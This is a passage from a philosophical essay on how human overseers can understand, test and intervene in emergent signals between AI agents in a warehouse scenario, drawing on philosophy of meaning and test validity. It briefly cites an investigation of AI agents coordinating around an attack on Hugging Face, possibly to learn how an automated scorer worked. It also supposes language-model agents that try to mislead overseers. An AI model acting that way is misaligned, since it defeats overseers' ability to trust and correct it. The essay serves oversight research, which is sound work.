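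All of this is correct. It doesn't count against an overseer who speaks English, but it shows that the overseer's grasp of m2 depends on how well an English word fits the signal. In English, a burst bag of flour is a spill. If every spill in training was liquid, the camera agent might send m1 for flour, and a gloss that had been right in every training round would mislead an overseer who relied on the ordinary sense of "spill". The translations by Levy and colleagues carry the same risk on a larger scale, because a fluent caption suggests many details that a sequence of six symbols may not have conveyed.

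A theory like Davidson's avoids Dummett's objection by using English words instead of mentioning them. Where a manual might state that m2 means the same as "spill or person", such a theory would state that m2 is true if and only if there is a spill or a person in the aisle. Anyone who knows this knows something about the aisle and not just about two expressions.

### True pairings and meanings

John Foster objected in 1976 that this knowledge still falls short. The difficulty starts with "if and only if", which requires only that both sides be true or both false. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green, but "Snow is white" has nothing to do with grass. Davidson could exclude this pairing by requiring a theory to fit how people use each word in many sentences. People use "snow" when there is snow around, whether or not there is any grass.

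Foster argued that someone might know everything a good theory states without knowing that it is a good theory. For all they know, their pairings could be like the one about grass. They would know when each sentence is true, but they would not be justified in concluding that this is what it means. Davidson answered that an interpreter must also know that the theory meets the requirements. Foster thought this addition would rely on the notion of what a theory states, which is too close to the notion of meaning that Davidson wanted to explain.

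That last problem matters to a philosopher who wants to define meaning in terms of truth, but an overseer can use the notion of meaning without defining it. Foster's original point matters more to the overseer. Suppose an overseer inherits a sheet that pairs m2 with "the cart is about to stop". The pairing is true in every round, but the sheet doesn't show whether it gives the signal's meaning, its effect or a coincidence. The rules that Vanderplaetse and colleagues extract have the same limitation, because they list only which attributes accompany which symbols. The overseer also needs to know how someone made the table, which alternatives they tested and what they took "means" to require.

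In *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*, Green (2009) imagines a reliable source telling you that a sentence in Hopi, a language you don't speak, means that some alligators are bigger than most footballs. You now know what the sentence means, but it is doubtful that you understand it, because you can't see how its parts produce that meaning.

This applies to an overseer who looks up "smoke in aisle 7" in a table of 90 whole signals, but not to m2, which has no parts. Green compares the simplest meaningful items in a language to tools, and thinks that understanding one means knowing how to use it properly. On that view, a table could be enough for understanding m2, but only if the overseer learned from it how to use m2 properly.

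### Understanding as an ability

Dummett thought that anyone who knows a language must be able to show that knowledge in what they do. Stokhof discusses this demand in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* as part of Dummett's criticism of Davidson. An overseer with a decoding table can partly meet the demand by saying what is in the aisle when m2 arrives. But having the table doesn't guarantee that the overseer can use it in time or cope with a garbled signal.

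Dummett also distinguished a standing ability to understand an expression from understanding it on a particular occasion. Longworth (2009), in *A Plea for Understanding*, illustrates the difference with "He is too intelligent to expect us to beat", which baffles most people at first although they know all the words and can work it out. Longworth argues that understanding what someone says is more than knowing what they said, because we can come to know what they said in ways that don't involve understanding. For example, if a colleague called out "hazard" whenever m2 appeared, an overseer could know what each signal conveyed without being able to interpret any of them.

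Dean Pettit argues that someone can understand a word without knowing what it means. In an example that Green discusses, a traveller in Germany asks an old man what "Krankenschwester" means, and he correctly answers "It means nurse." But the man is senile, speaks no English and says the same thing to every tourist. The traveller's belief is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Yet the traveller can now use the word correctly and interpret other people's uses of it, so Pettit concludes that the traveller understands it. In *Understanding language*, Pettit (2003) also argues that understanding doesn't even require a belief about meaning.

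Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennet respond that the traveller does know what the word means. They argue that if two people had bet on whether he knew, the one who said yes should win. Green replies that this verdict seems right only if we count any true belief as knowledge.

Green mainly objects to Pettit's step from correct use to understanding. Suppose you win a gadget in a raffle, have no idea what it is for, and attach it to the power meter on your bicycle as a pure guess. If the guess is right, you are disposed to use the gadget correctly from that moment, but you don't understand what it is for until you have tried it and seen it work. Similarly, the traveller comes to understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations, because by then somebody would have corrected a mistake.

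Suppose an overseer finds a table where somebody assigned the glosses "clear" and "hazard" to m1 and m2 by tossing a coin. The table has an even chance of being right. If it is, the overseer will interpret every signal as well as someone who has tested the table, and Pettit would have to say that the two understand the signals equally well. Green would say that the overseer doesn't understand them yet.

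Green's view fits an overseer's needs better, because someone who tested the table knows which tests to repeat after the agents are retrained, while someone who chose it by coin toss has no reason to trust it even now. But Green's traveller gets corrections from other speakers, and an overseer who only watches signals gets none. If the coin had landed the other way, the overseer could discover the mistake only by visiting the aisle or seeing what the cart does.

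Pettit (2010), in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*, argues that native speakers usually perceive what others are saying rather than infer it from what they know about the language. The paper supports this with evidence that brain damage can impair speech comprehension in much the same ways as it impairs face recognition. On this view, fluent speakers can trust what they hear without first having evidence that their grasp of the language is correct, just as someone who sees a desk needs no prior proof that their eyes work. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, needs evidence for every part of their theory of the language.

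After years in the job, an overseer might see m2 and think "hazard" as directly as someone reads a printed word. But Pettit is describing native speakers, who live among people using the same language and whose habits change along with it. If retraining reversed the camera agent's code overnight, the experienced overseer would still read m2 as "hazard" when it now meant the aisle was clear, while a newcomer who slowly looked up each signal in a table tested that morning would read it correctly.

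## Which account an overseer's understanding should satisfy

Whether the experienced overseer or the newcomer with the table understands m2 depends on what an overseer needs to do with it.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend this approach for AI systems in general. They treat understanding as a set of abilities, grouped into recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The abilities that matter depend on who needs to understand the system and why. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant may want the reason for one decision, while a developer may need to know whether the whole system is fair. Researchers can also test abilities, which is an advantage because people are poor judges of how well they understand something. Speith and colleagues cite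 a study by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they had systematically overestimated their understanding.

### Five tasks

An overseer in the warehouse has to infer what the camera agent saw, predict what the cart will do, notice false signals, explain why the agent sent a signal, and sometimes intervene by sending or blocking one.

Informational content is the best guide to what the camera agent saw. An overseer who knows the agent's rule and how common each state is can work out the probability of a person given m2 on any shift. Functional content would mislead the overseer, because under the current formula m2 means "person" even at night, when 25 out of 26 uses are for spills. Knowing a sender's intentions helps only if they affect how often it sends a signal in each state, as they do when the sender lies.

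The overseer can't tell from any of this what the cart will do. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, states a general "downstream principle", that the agent receiving a signal ultimately determines its outcome. The overseer therefore has to learn the cart's rule separately. A log of signals and acts is enough while conditions stay the same, but it won't show whether the cart is responding to the signal or to its own view of the aisle. Accounts of meaning as use are more helpful here, because an overseer who takes the camera agent's place will soon find out what each signal brings about.

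To notice a false signal, the overseer needs a standard of correctness, which probabilities don't provide. The accounts based on function, a nearby equilibrium and common interest all provide one. To tell which signals fail that standard, the overseer also needs independent evidence about the aisle, such as a floor sensor, or some knowledge of what triggers false alarms. Inferential role connects the standard to the evidence, because an overseer who knows that m2 excludes a clear aisle can conclude that m2 is false if the aisle turns out to be empty.

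There can be several answers to why the camera agent sent m2. One, found by studying the network, is that there was a dark shape in the image. Another, given by functional content, is that stopping for people earned a high payoff in training. If the sender has intentions, the overseer also needs to know its purpose, which may be unclear even when the signals are in English. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents exchanged around an attack on the company Hugging Face. The investigators at first mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage of a project. Even with the agents' written reasoning, it was often unclear whether an agent had joined mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked or to find solutions to its task.

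Intervening requires the most knowledge. Suppose the overseer suspects glare and wonders whether to override m2 by sending m1, which would make the cart go. Let p be the probability that the aisle is clear, and suppose that a spill and a person are otherwise equally likely. Going earns 4p − 4(1 − p) on average, and stopping earns 2.5(1 − p), so going is better only if p is above 62%. At night, when any hazard is almost certainly a spill, the threshold falls to 26%. No gloss for m2 contains these thresholds. The overseer needs the probabilities, the payoffs and the cart's rule to work them out.

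Blocking a signal is riskier than sending one. The camera agent sends m1 or m2 in every round, so the cart has never learned what to do when no signal arrives. If an overseer blocks m1 to keep the cart from moving, it might move anyway. Sending m2 would be safer, because the log shows how the cart responds to it.

Each account therefore leads to a different test, and an overseer could pass any one of these tests and still fail badly at something else:

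| Account | What the overseer must know | Data needed | Test | Failure that a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | How common each state is and how often the sender uses each signal in it | A log of states and signals | Give the probability of each state in new rounds | Not noticing that the cart has reversed its rule |
| Function | Which states explain why the agents keep using the signal | Both agents' rules, all the payoffs, and what keeps the protocol in place | Sort signals into true and false when told the state | Not knowing when to expect a false signal |
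| Speaker's intention | What the sender wants the receiver to think or do, and how it expects the receiver to recognise this | The sender's signals when it has different information about the receiver | Predict how the sender will adapt to a new receiver | Believing a sender that is honestly mistaken |
| Use | How to play both roles with every partner | Practice in the game, with feedback | Replace each agent in turn, including in unfamiliar states | Succeeding by a rule that differs from the agents' in untested states |
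| Inferential role | What each signal excludes, permits, challenges or withdraws | Exchanges of several signals, including new sequences | Say what follows from an unfamiliar sequence | Reasoning correctly from a false signal |

The overseer can leave out the row on intention for the original camera agent, because that agent has no intentions. The row on inferential role becomes important once the cart can question a signal and the camera agent can withdraw it.

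### Is one account basic?

If one account were basic, an overseer could learn that one and derive the others. Skyrms and Barrett come close to saying that information is basic. They regard its transfer as fundamental because all signaling in nature involves it. In their view, meaning "crystallizes" out of a signaling practice as it settles into a pattern, and a signal's meaning can then differ from the information it carries. The formula for functional content seems to support them, since it starts from the probability of each state given the signal.

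But the formula also uses payoffs, which we cannot derive from probabilities. Suppose the designers had swapped the payoffs for spills and people, so that the penalty was 8 points for driving into a spill and zero for driving on with a person in the aisle. The good protocol would still be an equilibrium, and the log of states, signals and acts could be identical, but the functional content of m2 would change from "person" to "spill". An overseer who knew every probability in the warehouse but not the payoffs could not tell which of the two contents m2 had.

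Skyrms and Barrett can accept this, because their own account also depends on where the agents' interests coincide. Their claim is more plausible as a claim about the origins of meaning. Signals may have carried information long before they meant anything, but it doesn't follow that we can work out what they mean from that information alone.

Grice suspected that what speakers mean on particular occasions is the basic kind of meaning, and Brandom explains meaning by starting from inference. An overseer could not start from either in the warehouse, because nobody there means anything by m2 and neither agent infers one signal from another.

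### Different accounts for different purposes

Shea and colleagues treat informational and functional content as two concepts with separate uses. They ask which notions of content help to explain signaling, and do not try to match common-sense intuitions about meaning. Skyrms and Barrett also doubt that there has to be one "right" account in every detail, and note that the rival proposals agree in many cases.

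One of Shea and colleagues' examples suggests that even two concepts may be too few. The sender uses one signal in states 1 and 2 and another in states 3 and 4, and all four states are equally likely. Without signals, the receiver would choose a safe act that always gives each agent a payoff of 2. After the first signal, it chooses an act that gives the sender 5 and itself 0 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. Both agents benefit from this signal on average, since each gets 2.5, but the sender gets more than 2 only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2.

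The functional content of the signal is therefore "state 1" for the sender and "state 2" for the receiver. The combined content is undefined, because there is no state in which both do better. An overseer who wants to know whether the signal is false in state 1 has to decide whose interests count. Shea and colleagues consider merging the two states, so that the signal means "state 1 or state 2" for both agents. But they have no rule for when to merge states that avoids turning every case of partial pooling into perfect signaling.

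A pluralist about understanding can say that an overseer understands a signal well enough if they know what their purpose requires. This can make understanding too easy to achieve. Whatever an overseer knows about m2 is enough for some purpose, so any failure could be excused as a failure at some other purpose. Purposes can also change without warning. Someone whose job is to keep deliveries on time may have to decide whether there is a person in front of the cart.

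The pluralist can answer by choosing the tasks before the test and including those that would arise in an emergency. This makes the standard demanding again, because a single decision can require the knowledge described by several accounts, as the decision about overriding m2 did. The overseer's purpose determines which kinds of knowledge it needs, and an overseer with all five tasks needs many of them.

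An overseer also has to recognise when their knowledge no longer applies. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes skills from other abilities partly by the fact that people have some control over when they use a skill. The experienced overseer who still read m2 as "hazard" after retraining lacked this control. The problem had not shown during the years when that reading was correct, because the overseer had no reason to withhold it.

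### Understanding in the full sense

Someone might object that all this is only knowledge *about* a signal, and that fully understanding it means grasping what somebody meant by it, or what a speaker committed themselves to by using it. On this view, an overseer who knows everything about the warehouse understands the camera agent only as an engineer understands a machine.

Reserving the word "understand" has a practical benefit. When we understand what a person tells us, we can usually ask for reasons and expect the person to correct a mistake. The original camera agent can't explain its signals or take them back. But managers who hear that their staff "understand the agents' signals" may assume that the staff can rely on m2 as they would on a colleague's word.

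This view fails to distinguish between very different overseers. One has tested every gloss, knows the cart's rule and can recognise glare, while another chose the glosses by tossing a coin. Neither understands m2 in the full sense, but we would still need a word for the difference between them, and that difference could determine whether the cart hits someone.

Even when an agent has intentions, understanding them is not enough. Suppose an agent sincerely wants to tell the cart about a spill but has mistaken a shadow for one. An overseer who knows exactly what the agent means and believes it will wrongly conclude that there is a spill in the aisle.

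The agents in the original game have no intentions for an overseer to recognize, so no amount of study would let the overseer meet this requirement. The requirement makes more sense for agents built on language models. If such an agent adapts its signals to what it expects the receiver to believe, an overseer who ignores its intentions will make worse predictions and will be less likely to notice when it is trying to mislead them.

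### What a test score shows

The same disagreements affect tests of how well people understand a protocol. Psychologists met a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that an employer may not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but may use a block test because it predicts an outcome the employer does care about. That outcome is the criterion, and the test is valid to the extent that its scores predict it. A test can also be valid because its items systematically sample the tasks that matter.

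Construct validity concerns the claim that a score measures a quality that no single criterion defines. Suppose a test score correlates with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. We can use the score to predict sweating without any theory. But if we say that the test measures anxiety, we have to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. We also have to say what else anxious people do and check whether high scorers do it. Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a quality with observable behaviour a nomological network. Understanding the protocol is also a quality that no single criterion defines, so claims about it need such a network.

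The share of agents' messages that arrive in a valid format is the easiest score to collect, but it doesn't show whether the agents interpret those messages alike. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) survey 18 technical standards for communication among language-model agents and between agents and their tools. They separate delivery and format from agreement about what a message means. A request to "Book a flight to Springfield" can arrive intact and in the right format even if the two agents have different Springfields in mind. Thirteen of the standards explicitly provide for delivery, but at least ten offer little or no support for clarifying questions, such as which Springfield is meant. These ratings are based mainly on the standards' specifications, so agents that use the standards may still ask for clarification on their own initiative.

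A score for guessing the state is more informative, but to interpret it we need to know what score someone could get without the signals. By day, an overseer who reads every signal correctly can name the state in only 75% of rounds, because a spill and a person are equally likely after m2. At night, an overseer who ignores the signals and always answers "clear" is right 74% of the time. A score of 74% would therefore be close to the best possible by day but no evidence of understanding at night.

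Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar fault in tests of empathy. Many studies had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict someone's answers to a questionnaire after observing them briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on traits that affected how the judge saw everyone. A high score was therefore not evidence that a judge was good at reading a particular person.

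We could check whether an overseer is using the signals by shuffling them between rounds. This would lower the daytime score of an overseer who relied on them from 75% to 37.5%, but would not change the nighttime score of an overseer who always answered "clear". If the score falls as predicted, we can conclude that the overseer can infer those states from that sender's signals at those frequencies. That ability is enough for an overseer who only has to report what is in the aisle, so we don't need to claim any further understanding.

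An overseer's score for predicting the cart's act supports a conclusion about the cart under the test's conditions, but it doesn't show what the overseer knows about the aisle. It doesn't even show that the signals affect the cart, unless the test included rounds in which someone swapped the signals.

Success with new combinations is better evidence that an overseer has learned the parts of a code, because a memorised list doesn't contain the answers. But the combinations must be new, unlike most of the signals for new photographs in Levy and colleagues' experiment. The test must also sample the combinations well. If one of the ten missing combinations in the larger warehouse is irregular, a test of five chosen at random has an even chance of leaving it out. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about the sender's code, since the receiver may have learned each pair of signals as a single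 unit.

Cronbach and Meehl suggest further checks that would apply to overseers. One is to see what coaching improves. If coaching improves both children's scores on an intelligence test and their schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. We could likewise coach overseers in guessing the state and see whether they also get better at recognising false alarms and deciding when to override m2. Another check is to watch how people arrive at their answers. An overseer who names the right state by looking at the clock, because spills usually happen after lunch, has not learned to read the signals.

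These methods could also help settle whether understanding a protocol is one quality or several. Cronbach and Meehl note that correlations between tests can show how to divide a construct into more meaningful parts. Suppose many overseers took a separate test for each of the five tasks. If those who did well on one test usually did well on the rest, and general intelligence did not explain this, we would have a reason to treat understanding as one quality. We could then teach half of the overseers the payoffs and nothing else. If the arguments about the warehouse are right, that half should get better at recognising false signals and deciding when to intervene, but no better at inferring what the camera agent saw. That result would support pluralism about human understanding of protocols.

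A test of understanding would not persuade everyone, because people who define a quality differently can't rely on the same evidence that a test measures it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person takes aggressiveness to mean openly attacking others, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks that understanding requires grasping an intention will not accept a test based on probabilities. Researchers who publish a test of understanding should therefore say which account they are using and what else they expect high scorers to be able to do. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have set out such expectations in nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows whether many popular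 measures are valid.
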